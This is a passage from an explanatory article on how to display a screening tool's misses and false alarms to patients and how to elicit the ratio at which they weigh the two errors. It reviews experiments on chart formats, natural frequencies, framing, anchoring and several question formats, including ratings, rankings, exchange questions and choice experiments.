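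Everyone answered the same 11 questions. Four asked for a number in the display, such as how many defendants in group A the tool had labelled high risk although they did not reoffend. Another four asked people to compare the groups or work out a percentage. The last three asked what would happen to a new defendant, for example how likely someone who will not reoffend is to get a high-risk label. The results were as follows:

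| | Standard matrix | Change with plain labels | Further change with flow chart | Further change with bar chart | Further change with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a number (of 4) | 2.75 | +0.83* | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Comparing (of 4) | 2.63 | +0.23 | +0.30* | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| Predicting (of 3) | 1.27 | +0.47* | +0.33* | +0.28* | +0.06 |
| All questions (of 11) | 6.65 | +1.54* | +0.73* | +0.39 | +0.02 |
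| "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) | 2.91 | +2.20* | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.07 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last three columns compare each chart with the matrix that had plain labels.

Plain labels gave the largest gain and took a designer almost no effort. They helped most with finding a number and did little for comparisons, which include the questions about percentages. Two of those questions were about the figures that differ so much at setting C: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had labelled high risk, and the share of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend. The flow chart improved comparisons, probably because its arrows show which group a number comes from.

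The evidence is weaker for the flow chart than for plain labels. Based on the reported standard error, the flow chart's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4 questions, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing three charts at once. When Shen and colleagues compared the charts directly, the flow chart did significantly better than the tree but not significantly better than the bar chart.

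People did not feel that they understood any of the charts better than the relabelled matrix. Shen and colleagues suggest that the new charts were unfamiliar, and one participant asked for a table instead. A clinic that chooses the display patients say is clearest may therefore not choose the one they read most accurately.

The flow chart and tree in this experiment started with the tool's label and then divided each group by what people did. This order suits someone who has just received a flag and wants to know what it means. For choosing a threshold, it helps to start with people's health, because the 50 ill and 950 healthy people stay the same at every setting and only the numbers after the split change. At setting C, the chart would divide the 50 ill people into 46 whom the tool finds and 4 whom it misses, and the 950 healthy people into 150 who get a false alarm and 800 who do not.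 An interface can also show the charts for two settings side by side and ask which setting is better.

Even with the flow chart, people answered only about 9 of 11 questions correctly. The experiment also covered a single topic and did not require anyone to say which error was worse. A clinic could adapt the 11 questions to its own display and ask them before the trade-off questions, then explain whatever a patient got wrong.

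### Bars, curves and tables

A clinic has to show several thresholds at once, which Shen and colleagues' displays did not do. The usual chart for this is the ROC curve, which plots the share of ill people the tool finds against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. In the screening example, moving from B to C raises the share of ill people found from 80% to 92% and the share of healthy people flagged from 6.3% to 15.8%. That means 6 fewer misses and 90 more false alarms. On the curve, the move looks like a good exchange because the point goes up by 12 percentage points and right by only 9.5. The curve doesn't show that there are 19 healthy people for every ill one.

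Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, designed a bar chart that shows counts. Each threshold has two bars, one for the real cases and one for the others, with a horizontal line across both. Cases the tool flagged are above the line, and those it did not flag are below. At setting C, the bar for ill people would have 46 above the line and 4 below, and the bar for healthy people would have 150 above and 800 below. Real cases are in strong colours, blue for hits and red for misses, while false alarms are black and correct passes are grey.

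The researchers compared this chart with ROC curves and with tables of counts. Their 18 participants were six people who worked in machine learning, six who worked with mathematics but not machine learning, and six who did neither. Two people from each group used each display. They thought aloud as they answered 15 questions, six of which were about a system with two classes and an adjustable threshold.

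Both expert groups gave almost no wrong answers to these six questions with any display, though they were more confident with bars than with ROC curves. The non-experts made more mistakes. Those who used the table were also overconfident, whereas those who used bars or curves were less confident, which better matched their accuracy. Everyone except the machine learning practitioners answered faster with bars.

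Each cell had only two people, so these differences are only hints, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues say that their results don't generalise. They had also designed the bar chart themselves, and they acknowledge that the table's colour shading was poorly scaled. The participants' accounts of their difficulties are more useful. Twelve of the 18 struggled with the technical terms, including some who worked in machine learning. One remarked that it was odd to call cancer the "positive" class. Ten mixed up the direction of errors, for instance by mistaking false alarms for misses. In the harder tasks with several classes, all but one of the people who used confusion matrices mixed up rows and columns, and so confused the two types of error.

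People who used ROC curves kept going back to the formulas for the two rates, and some read the rates as numbers of errors. The name "true positive rate" misled them into thinking the rate was a share of everything the tool had flagged, when it is a share of all real cases.

Three of the questions asked which threshold gave the most false alarms, the most misses or the fewest errors in total. Three others used the same data and had the same answers, but described a purpose, such as detecting cancer cells while limiting misses. Participants had to work hard to connect the terms with the purpose, for example to see that letting an intruder log in is a false positive. Several also wanted to know what the errors would lead to, and one complained of having no guidance on how to make the trade-off. So the screen should describe the consequences of each type of error next to the number of those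 errors.

Familiarity affected which display people preferred. After trying all three, most preferred the bars. But the four machine learning practitioners who had used a different display in the test kept to the ROC curve or the matrix, or wanted the bars only as an addition. A clinic might therefore keep the ROC curve for its data scientists and show patients the bars.

### A threshold that people can move

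An interface can let people move the threshold and watch the errors change, instead of showing a few fixed settings. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built one with a control bar that set the threshold for a model predicting whether defendants would reoffend. One version of the display showed each defendant as a dot in one of four quadrants, with correct and incorrect predictions in different colours. The other gave the same counts in plain text, grouped into correct and incorrect predictions. Both also let people trade the total number of errors against the difference in errors between groups of defendants.

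The researchers recruited 301 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 286 after an attention check. Of these, 93 used the dots, 86 used the text, and 107 answered the questions without any interface. Two of the six comprehension questions concerned trade-offs. People without an interface got 36.7% of these right, while those using the dots got 55.8% and those using the text got 65.6%. Both gains over no interface were significant. Based on the reported standard errors, the gap between the dots and the text could range from about 1 percentage point in favour of the dots to 20 in favour of the text. The study therefore gives designers no reason to prefer the dots, and perhaps a weak reason to prefer the text.

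People without an interface had seen no figures, so the comparison shows that seeing the errors at different thresholds helps. It doesn't show that moving the threshold oneself helps, since nobody saw the same figures in a static table. Research on health risks also leaves this question open. In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) did not find enough evidence that such graphics explain probabilities better than static graphics or numbers.

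As in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, people were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who used no interface rated their grasp of the trade-offs almost as highly as those who used one, but answered far fewer questions correctly.

The people who used an interface also chose the model that best fitted their values, and 29.4% of them chose the threshold in the middle of the range. This threshold produced the fewest errors in total, so it is the best choice for someone who considers the two errors equally bad (a cost ratio of 1). These people may have held that view, or they may have been unsure, since unsure people often settle on a middle option and a control bar has an obvious middle. They may also have simply tried to minimize the total number of errors, which the interface displayed at the top of the results.

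The second control let people reduce the difference in errors between groups by accepting more errors overall. In the data on black and white defendants, for example, cutting the difference from 158 to 21 raised the total from 1,253 to 1,651. Choices on this control clustered at the two ends, with 21.8% of people choosing the smallest difference and 16.8% the fewest errors, so people did not always choose the middle. On both controls, each popular choice gave the lowest value of a number shown at the top of the results. People may therefore have been minimising whichever figure the interface made prominent, though concern about fairness and accuracy would produce the same pattern.

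The clinic's four settings would help tell these explanations apart. Total errors are 40 at A, 70 at B, 154 at C and 331 at D, so someone minimising the total would choose A, at one end, while someone drawn to the middle would choose B or C. A clinic that used a movable threshold could also start it at a random position and leave the total out of the display.

Yu and colleagues also report that, among people who did not choose the middle, more were on the side of "reducing false negatives". They explain that these people preferred releasing defendants who might reoffend to detaining defendants who would not. But they define a false negative as the release of someone who goes on to reoffend, so reducing false negatives means detaining more people, which contradicts their explanation. Most of these participants had a cost ratio above 1 if the label is correct, but below 1 if the explanation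 is correct. Until someone establishes which is correct, the finding isn't evidence of which error people considered worse. Plain labels on the results, such as "wrongly detained" and "released and reoffended", would have made the contradiction easier to spot.

Seeing the trade-off also affected people's trust in algorithmic predictions. Of those who used an interface, 47.4% changed their level of trust, with 22.3% trusting the predictions more and 25.1% less. But 30% of people who only answered the questions, without an interface, also changed theirs, so the interface accounts for a difference of about 17 percentage points. Some participants trusted the tool more because they now understood it, while another concluded that its makers could adjust it to produce almost any result they wanted. People also judged the same error rate differently. One thought an accuracy of about 70% was fairly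 good, and another thought there were too many errors.

A change of trust in either direction can be reasonable, because both participants had learned something true, but it could distort a cost ratio. A patient who has just concluded that the tool is arbitrary may choose the setting that flags the fewest people to keep the tool away from patients. That choice looks like a judgement that false alarms are very bad. An interface can guard against this by offering "do not use the tool" as a separate answer.

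Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts in criminal justice. All six identified the trade-offs correctly, but they disagreed about whether the dots or the text were clearer. One imagined stakeholders who consider a false positive three times as bad as a false negative. This cost ratio of 1/3 gives a threshold of 75%.

### Counting people instead of stating probabilities

Research on health risks has tested the choice between counts and percentages far more thoroughly than research on AI has. Most of it uses one kind of problem, which is to work out how likely it is that someone with a positive test is ill. In probabilities, the problem for setting C states that 5% of people are ill and that the tool flags 92% of the ill and 15.8% of the healthy. The answer is

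0.05 × 0.92 / (0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.158) = 0.046 / 0.196 = 23.5%.

In counts, the tool flags 46 of the 50 ill people and 150 of the 950 healthy ones, so 46 of the 196 flagged people are ill. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes them as whole numbers that show how each part relates to its whole. Readers don't have to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already include it.

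*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many experiments in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems presented with counts and 4% solved them with probabilities. Diagrams add to the benefit, but mainly when they contain counts. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, students who had only text solved 26% of problems with counts and 2% with probabilities. With a tree diagram or a two-by-two table, the rates were 51% and 6%.

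Even with counts, most people still fail to work out what share of flagged people are ill, and Weber and colleagues found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating. An interface can do the calculation and state that 46 of 196 flagged people are ill. The experiments are limited evidence about error displays, because a patient weighing misses against false alarms doesn't have to do this calculation. But they do show that people lose track of denominators when they see only percentages, which would also affect how they make trade-offs.

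How much counts help depends on the format they are compared with and on the reader. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* compared counts with a format that uses odds and states how many times as likely a positive result is in ill people as in healthy ones. With counts, 36.2% of answers were correct, against 21.6% with odds. The researchers preregistered the test, meaning they published their plan in advance. The difference was clear overall but not among the psychology students, who made up about half of the 329 participants.

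Counts also lose their advantage when people have too much else to remember. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, some participants had to keep letters in mind while they solved the problem, and under a heavy load they did no better with counts than with probabilities. A patient who has to remember setting B while looking at setting C is in a similar position, so both settings should stay on the screen.

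Designers often show counts as icon arrays, grids of small figures with the affected people in a different colour. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a clinical review, recommends them because they reduce denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many people something affects but overlook the size of the whole group. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial on a collection of studies, reports that grids helped patients with weak number skills the most.

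*Too Worried to Judge* compared frequencies shown as icons with the same frequencies written as text. People found information about breast cancer easier to understand with icons, rating its difficulty 3.04 on average, against 4.07 for text. The difference was similar for high blood pressure. Icons also helped people distinguish between the two diseases. Their average ratings of how likely each disease was were 3.89 and 5.20 with icons, and 4.39 and 4.86 with text. The easier display was therefore also more informative, unlike in the study by Shen and colleagues.

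Icon arrays can also change how worrying a risk seems. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* tested them after American health authorities had announced a rare side effect of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. People who saw an array of the very small risk did not become more averse to the vaccine, while others did. The array corrected an exaggerated fear, but a screening clinic cannot assume that patients exaggerate the importance of a miss. The 4 patients missed at setting C are hard to spot beside the 150 false alarms in an array of 1,000 people, but easy to see in an array of only the 50 who are ill.

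The clinic could show one array of 1,000 people, with the 50 who are ill grouped together. Patients would then see how small that group is and how much of it the tool misses. The same array would show false alarms at the same scale. Leaving out the unaffected people would be a mistake, because Ancker, Benda and colleagues' systematic review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, lists arrays that show only the affected people among the formats that change how people perceive a probability.

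*From numerical to empathy* found that people who read a small probability as "1 in X" judged it to be about 24 points higher than people who read it as a number out of 100. Percentages also produced judgements about 14 points higher than numbers out of 100 did. For large probabilities, "1 in X" lowered judgements by about 30 points. An interface that described misses as "1 in 250 people" and false alarms as "150 in 1,000" would thus make misses seem more common than if it described them as "4 in 1,000". Using the same denominator for both errors avoids this.

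*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* describes experiments on medical treatments, one of them with 1,539 people, in which some participants read about a patient with a bad outcome. The story influenced decisions even when people also saw the statistics or an icon array. If a clinic illustrates a missed diagnosis with a patient's story, it shouldn't rely on the figures next to it to offset the story's influence.

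### Describing an error as a gain or a loss

The same result can be described by its successes or its failures. Setting C finds 46 of the 50 ill people and misses 4. It correctly clears 800 healthy people and raises a false alarm for 150. A sentence that gives the successes for ill people and the failures for healthy people ("finds 46 of 50", "150 false alarms") could well lead readers to give false alarms more weight than a sentence that does the reverse ("misses 4 of 50", "correctly clears 800"). Psychologists call the influence of such wording a framing effect.

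Ancker, Benda and colleagues conclude in their systematic review that gain and loss framing affects how people perceive probabilities and feel about them. They find much weaker evidence that the way numbers are presented changes what people do or intend to do. Answering a trade-off question falls between these two kinds of outcome, because people give a judgement that later determines an action.

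The framing effect is not reliable in every setting. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports three experiments in which people received an inactive cream and information about a possible side effect. In one experiment, people who read a count of how many would get the side effect put its likelihood at 37.9 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who read the positive version as a count. With percentages, the averages were 29.9 for the negative version and 27.7 for the positive one. The framing effect was not statistically significant in this experiment, though it was in the same direction as an effect in an earlier one. If the pattern is real, counts make people more sensitive to negative wording, which would be a drawback of the format that otherwise works best. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* found that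 framing did not affect choices between a safe and a risky option when the risky option offered only a low probability of gain.

Vague words can mislead more than either frame. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which 584 people read a consent form for an imaginary trial of a drug for a fatal nerve disease. One version said there was "some but very small chance" of benefit, and the other said that benefit was "not guaranteed". People who read the second version thought improvement was significantly more likely. A screening interface that said the tool "may occasionally miss a case" would also leave patients to guess how often.

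A designer can avoid choosing a frame by always giving both the correct and incorrect counts, for example "finds 46 of the 50 ill people and misses 4; correctly clears 800 of the 950 healthy people and raises a false alarm for 150". This wording is long, but it contains all four numbers of the confusion matrix and a denominator for each.

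## Choosing the form of the question

Once a patient can read the four settings, the clinic can ask for the cost ratio outright, have the patient rate or rank the settings, or infer the ratio from a series of choices. The same person can give different ratios depending on the form of the question, and the difference can be large enough to change which setting the clinic should use.

### Asking for the ratio outright

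The shortest form is a direct question about the ratio, such as "How many healthy people could the tool flag by mistake before that became as bad as missing one ill person?" The answer is the cost ratio, so nobody has to infer it. This form assumes that people can compare two very different harms with a single number, and that they picture the right consequences when they do.

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, put a similar question to American women in a postal survey about X-ray screening for breast cancer. Of the 479 women whose answers they analysed, none of whom had ever had the disease, 63% said 500 or more false alarms would be acceptable for each life saved, and 37% said 10,000 or more. The researchers put the real number between 30 and 200, assuming that screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves 2 to 6 lives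 and that 200 to 400 of the women get a false alarm within ten years. The low end is roughly 200 false alarms divided by 6 lives, and the high end is 400 divided by 2.

Exaggerated faith in screening did not seem to explain these answers. None of the women thought screening removed the risk of dying of breast cancer, and on average they rated not smoking and regular exercise as more beneficial. Inexperience with false alarms did not explain the answers either, since 39% of the 76 women who had had a biopsy after a false alarm would still accept 10,000 or more.

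Kerlikowske and Ernster (2000), in *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, doubted that the survey had measured women's true tolerance, because it had not described the physical and psychological effects that can follow a false alarm. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites two European studies in which women who had a false alarm were still worse off psychologically three years later than women who had a clear result, but an American study found that the extra anxiety had gone within a year.

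An answer of 10,000 is also hard to read as a trade-off. If screening saves 2 lives per 1,000 women over 12 years, 10,000 false alarms per life would mean 20,000 false alarms, more than the 12,000 mammograms those women would have at one a year. The women who gave this answer may have meant that false alarms should not count against screening at all, which would fit the survey's finding that 62% did not want to take false alarms into account when deciding whether to be screened. If so, a clinic that used 10,000 in the threshold formula would be treating general support for screening as a measured trade-off.

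The survey also asked about lives saved, which is a different unit from misses avoided. If it takes five avoided misses to save one life, 500 false alarms per life saved equals only 100 false alarms per miss avoided. The clinic would need to know how often a miss leads to death before it could use such an answer.

Asking what people would accept, without looking for their limit, reveals even less. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian body that issues screening guidelines, describes telephone interviews with 106 women in which a ratio of 25 false alarms per life saved did not change their willingness to be screened. For the women who were willing, this shows only that their limit was above 25. Two further American studies found that most women in their forties might accept a few hundred false alarms to prevent one death, but neither looked for an upper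 limit.

### Ratings and sliders

A rating covers one setting at a time: "Setting C misses 4 of 50 ill people and raises a false alarm for 150 of 950 healthy people. How good is it, from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (ideal)?" Ratings are quick to give, and they show which settings a person finds intolerable. To get a cost ratio from them, the clinic has to assume that every step on the scale is an equal improvement.

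Suppose that avoiding 5 misses raises a patient's rating from 4 to 6, and removing 50 false alarms raises it from 7 to 8. If every step on the scale represents the same improvement, each miss is worth 0.4 points and each false alarm 0.02, so a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. But if the step from 7 to 8 represents twice as much improvement as each lower step, a false alarm is worth 0.04 points and a miss counts only 10 times as much. A ratio of 20 leads to setting C, and a ratio of 10 leads to setting B.

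People do space the steps unevenly, though not by much. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to place the points of a life satisfaction scale along a line, so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. On a measure that runs from 0 when the gaps are equal to 1 when a single gap covers the whole range, the average was 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 papers to test how uneven spacing could change them. For about three quarters of the results on wellbeing in leading economics journals, no plausible spacing could reverse the direction of the effect. The size of one effect relative to another, such as that of unemployment relative to income, was much less robust. A cost ratio is also a relative size, so ratings are better for ruling out settings than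 for choosing a threshold.

A slider lets people set the ratio directly, with an instruction such as "Drag the handle to the number of false alarms that is as bad as one miss." It gives a precise number, and people can adjust their answer before committing to it. But it works only if the handle's starting position, the middle of the track and the two ends don't influence the answer. In the study by Yu and colleagues, nearly 30% of people left a threshold control at its middle position or moved it there, for reasons that remain unclear.

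The spacing of the track also matters. On an evenly spaced track from 1 to 100, the ratios from 4 to 15, all of which lead to setting B, take up 11% of the length, so a small slip of the hand can change the setting. On a logarithmic track, where each doubling of the ratio covers the same distance, those ratios take up 29%.

### Comparing whole settings

In a pairwise comparison, people choose between two settings: "Setting B misses 10 of 50 ill people and raises 60 false alarms. Setting C misses 4 and raises 150. Which would you rather have?" They don't have to produce a number, and the question resembles the decision the clinic will eventually make. One answer shows only whether they consider missing an ill person more or less than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so learning more takes more questions. People can also contradict themselves by preferring B to C, C to D and D to B, which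 no single ratio can explain.

A ranking covers all the settings at once: "Put settings A, B, C and D in order from best to worst." It yields more than the favourite. A person with a cost ratio of *R* judges the settings by their total costs, which are 20*R* + 20 for A, 10*R* + 60 for B, 4*R* + 150 for C and *R* + 330 for D. Working out where each pair of totals is equal gives seven possible orders:

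| Cost ratio | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 to 8.1 | B, A, C, D |
| 8.1 to 15 | B, C, A, D |
| 15 to 16.3 | C, B, A, D |
| 16.3 to 30 | C, B, D, A |
| 30 to 60 | C, D, B, A |
| Above 60 | D, C, B, A |

Four settings can be ranked in 24 orders, so the other 17 don't fit any single cost ratio. Someone who gives one of these, such as "B, D, A, C", has misread the display, answered carelessly or judged the settings by something other than a fixed ratio, and the clinic should find out which.

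Ranking becomes harder as the list grows. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, tried lists of four to six items while preparing an experiment with 432 people. Longer lists generally made it easier to recover the true order but took participants more effort, and the researchers settled on five items. Their questions had factual answers, such as which films had earned the most. Ranking error rates may well be harder, because every item has two numbers and no order is correct for everyone.

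### Weighing one change against another

An exchange question fixes every number except one and asks the patient to supply it: "Setting B misses 10 ill people and raises 60 false alarms. Suppose another setting misses only 4. How many false alarms would make the two settings equally good to you?" A patient who answers 180 accepts 120 extra false alarms to avoid 6 misses, or 20 false alarms per miss avoided. The interface can also suggest a number and raise or lower it until the patient has no preference between the two settings.

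Like a stated ratio, this form gives a number, but it ties that number to totals the tool might really produce. It assumes that every false alarm in the range is equally bad, the 180th as much as the 61st. It fails when people take a shortcut. For example, someone who reasons that 60% fewer misses is worth 60% more false alarms will answer 96, which implies a ratio of only 6, even though they may never have thought about how bad either error is.

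Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements, or "swings", that each cover the full range of one kind of error: "Imagine a setting with 20 misses and 330 false alarms. You could cut the misses to 1 or the false alarms to 20. Which would you do first? If that improvement is worth 100 points, how many is the other one worth?" If a patient gives 100 points to the cut in misses and 50 to the cut in false alarms, each of the 19 misses avoided is worth 5.3 points and each of the 310 false alarms avoided is worth 0.16, so avoiding one miss is worth about as much as avoiding 33 false alarms. The method works well with several kinds of error because each extra kind adds one more swing to score. It depends on people noticing how large each swing is.

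Swing weighting also differs from the common question "How important are misses and false alarms to you?", which gives no ranges. A patient who answers that misses are twice as important could mean that one miss is as bad as two false alarms, or that the whole possible reduction in misses matters twice as much as the whole possible reduction in false alarms. With the ranges above, the second meaning would make one miss as bad as 33 false alarms.

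### Inferring the ratio from many choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people make a series of choices between options that differ in several features at once. One question might be: "Test 1 misses 4 ill people, raises 150 false alarms and gives results in two weeks. Test 2 misses 10, raises 60 and gives results in one week. Would you choose Test 1, Test 2 or no test?" A statistical model then estimates how much each feature influenced the choices.

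In the simplest model, each miss lowers an option's score by a weight *w*ₘ and each false alarm lowers it by a weight *w*𝒻. People usually, but not always, pick the option with the higher score. If C's score exceeds B's by *d*, the model predicts that people choose C with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). With weights of 0.4 for a miss and 0.02 for a false alarm, C gains 2.4 compared with B for its 6 fewer misses and loses 1.8 for its 90 extra false alarms. So *d* is 0.6, and people choose C about 65% of the time. The ratio of the weights, 0.4/0.02, means that one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms.

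The model allows for some inconsistency, so fitting it takes many answers, and researchers usually pool them across people. An average over the group can hide how much its members disagree. The model also assumes that people weigh every feature shown, but some will look only at the one they care about most.

Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, varied both kinds of error. In 12 questions, 250 women aged 40 to 80 in England and Wales chose between two imaginary tests and no screening. The tests differed in deaths from ovarian cancer, false alarms, misses and overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm. The introduction explained that people with a false alarm would have further, often invasive, tests and that about 3% of them would have unnecessary surgery. Kerlikowske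 and Ernster had found this kind of detail lacking in the earlier survey.

On average, the women would accept either 205 more false alarms or 2.59 more misses per 10,000 people screened to avoid one death. This implies that one miss was about as bad to them as 79 false alarms (205 / 2.59). The ratio excludes the main harm of missing a cancer, which is that the person may die of it, because the experiment counted deaths separately. It reflects only the women's other objections to a miss, such as false reassurance.

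Hall and colleagues also calculated how much each feature contributed to the choices. One miss weighed as much as 79 false alarms, but false alarms had a share of 30% and misses only 14%, which makes false alarms look twice as important. The shares came out this way because the tests had between 1,000 and 4,000 false alarms but only between 3 and 20 misses. If the highest number of false alarms had been 2,500, the same preferences would have given the two errors nearly equal shares. A clinic should use the ratio from such a study and ignore the shares, since they depend on the ranges tested.

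Of the 250 women, 117 called the task difficult or very difficult, and 12 failed a practice question by choosing a test that was worse than the alternative. The weight the women gave to false alarms also varied widely, with a spread almost as large as the average weight. A threshold based on the average would therefore suit many of them badly.

The figure in this experiment was 205 false alarms per death, while over a third of Schwartz and colleagues' respondents accepted 10,000. The two studies covered different diseases, countries and decades, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap is due to the form of the question. But stating an acceptable number lets respondents dismiss the false alarms, which they cannot do when they have to choose between tests with definite numbers of them.

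The wording of the error rates can undo much of the advantage of a choice experiment. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* (2025) surveyed English family doctors and members of the public about tests that look for many cancers at once. The survey varied both errors, but gave them as shares of the positive and negative results. The public read how many times out of 10 a test "gets it wrong" when it finds cancer, and for negative results they read phrases such as "very, very rarely (10 out of 1000 times)" and "incredibly rarely (5 out of 1000 times)". In this format, setting B would be wrong 6 out of 10 times when it flags someone and very, very rarely when it clears someone, while C would be wrong 8 out of 10 times and incredibly rarely. Few readers would guess from these descriptions that B misses 20% of the ill and C only 8%.

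Experiments on medical AI have often addressed other questions. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), Australians answered ten questions about imaginary screening programmes that differed in the role of AI, accuracy, privacy, waiting time and two other features. Accuracy was a single feature, described by comparison with radiologists. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 3,000 Americans about an AI tool's performance, the quality of its data, its governance and oversight by doctors. Such experiments can show how much accuracy people would give up for a doctor's involvement. They can show how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss only if the two errors vary separately. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the choice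 experiments on AI in health care and noted that nobody had yet systematically combined the experiments' findings on preferences.

A moderation team could adapt Hall and colleagues' design by offering pairs of filters that differ in how many harmful posts they leave up, how many legitimate posts they remove and how long an appeal takes. Appeal time would matter because it changes how bad a wrongful removal is.

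### Why the forms disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between choosing and matching. In the road safety experiment described earlier, saving lives counted for far more when people chose than when they matched. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) introduced the term "prominence effect" for this pattern. People can settle a choice by picking whichever option is better on the more important feature, which is easy to justify, but matching forces them to put a quantity on the less important one.

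In pairwise comparisons and choice experiments, people choose between options, while in exchange questions they match them, giving the number that would make two options equally good. The two forms can produce conflicting answers. A patient who considers misses more important might say that a setting with 4 misses could raise 130 false alarms before it was no better than B, a ratio of about 12. The same patient might then choose C over B, which implies a ratio above 15. Neither answer is clearly wrong. One reason to trust the choice is that the clinic must also choose between settings. But choosing also makes it easy to ignore the false alarms, which matter to the people who get them. Asking in both forms reveals the conflict, and agreement between the forms can later serve as a test of the answers.

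The prominence effect does not always predict which form will give the highest ratio. Schwartz and colleagues used a stated ratio, which requires a number, yet they received enormous answers. When a form sets no upper limit and people are weighing errors against a human life, some seem to use the number to express how strongly they feel.

Starting values also pull answers towards them, which psychologists call anchoring. In an exchange question, a patient may first answer "about equal" at 120 false alarms if the interface starts at 60 and counts up, but at 240 if it starts at 500 and counts down. These answers give ratios of 10 and 30. Sliders have the same problem. Suppose people move a handle only 80% of the way from its starting point to the answer they have in mind. A patient whose ratio is 12 will stop at 9.8 if the handle starts at 1, and at 29.6 if it starts at 100. The first answer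 leads to setting B and the second to setting C.

Random starting positions let a designer measure how much the starting position affects the answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur used them in their scale task, where a fixed starting arrangement might have suggested an answer. Across many respondents, they could see how far final positions still depended on the starting ones and correct for it. In the slider example, 20% of the starting position remains in the answer. Subtracting that part and dividing by 0.8 gives (9.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 12 in the first case and (29.6 − 20)/0.8 = 12 in the second. The correction assumes that the same share of the starting position remains in everyone's answer, so it is safer for a group than for one patient. Kaiser and Lepinteur also made people spend at least 60 seconds on the task and warned anyone who tried to continue without moving a handle.

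Ranges also distort the answers. When a feature's range shrinks, its swing weight should shrink in proportion, but people tend to adjust their points far too little. Suppose a patient has a true ratio of 20. If the clinic shows all four settings, misses run from 20 to 1 and false alarms from 330 to 20. Avoiding 19 misses is worth as much to this patient as avoiding 380 false alarms, so the swing in misses should get 100 points and the swing of 310 false alarms about 82.

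Now suppose the clinic drops setting D because it has too few doctors. Misses now range from 20 to 4, a swing worth 320 false alarms, and false alarms range from 150 to 20, a swing of 130. The patient should still give misses 100 points but should give false alarms only about 41. If the patient repeats the earlier 82 points, each of the 16 misses appears to be worth 6.25 points and each of the 130 false alarms 0.63. The ratio is then 10 false alarms per miss instead of 20, and the clinic would choose B instead of C even though the patient's view of the errors has not changed.

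Showing the numbers at both ends of each swing makes this mistake less likely, because the patient can see how large a change they are giving points to. The clinic can also ask the swing question over two different ranges. If the points hardly change, the clinic has reason to use another form of question.

### A comparison of six interfaces

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and posted in 2026) compares several of these forms. People judged versions of a text or an image, and software used their judgements to pick the next versions to show. The tasks carried no serious consequences, since a poor summary or an odd-looking photograph harmed nobody.

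The researchers collected data from 635 people online and kept the 360 who met their quality criteria, such as spending a minimum time on each round. Half of them worked on summaries of news articles, aiming to keep them short while preserving the meaning. The other half adjusted the colours of photographs to their own taste. In each half, 30 people used each of the six interfaces. Each person worked on three articles or three photographs. The first four rounds showed varied versions. After that, the software began to use the person's answers, and people could stop at any point up to a limit of 20 rounds.

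The study measured decision time, the number of rounds, how often people reported ties or clicked "I don't know", and how satisfied they were. It also tracked the quality of the summaries and images with automatic measures, and people's own ratings or the scores that the software inferred from their comparisons. The main differences in behaviour were as follows:

| What people did in each round | Main findings |
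|---|---|
| Rated one version on a slider | Needed more rounds than people who compared two versions or rated several |
| Picked the better of two versions, or called a tie | Decided faster in each round than people who ranked several versions |
| Rated several versions on separate sliders | Took longer per round than people who rated one version, but less time per version |
| Ranked several versions without ties | Clicked "I don't know" more often in the text task than people who could rank with ties |
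| Ranked several versions with ties allowed | Took longer per round than people who compared two, but no longer per version in the text task |
| Placed several versions on ranks labelled from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties and gaps allowed | Reported the most ties |

Ou and colleagues recommend the last interface, a list in which people can show how far apart the versions are. They write that it led to higher ratings or inferred scores than every other interface in both tasks. Their table of results supports this for the photographs. For the summaries, the table shows that the list had a significant advantage over rating one version, but not over rating several (p = 0.17) or over the two rankings without distances (p = 0.78 and 0.39). The difference between the list and the comparison of two versions is also significant for the summaries, but its sign is the opposite of the one for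 photographs, which would mean that comparing two versions did better.

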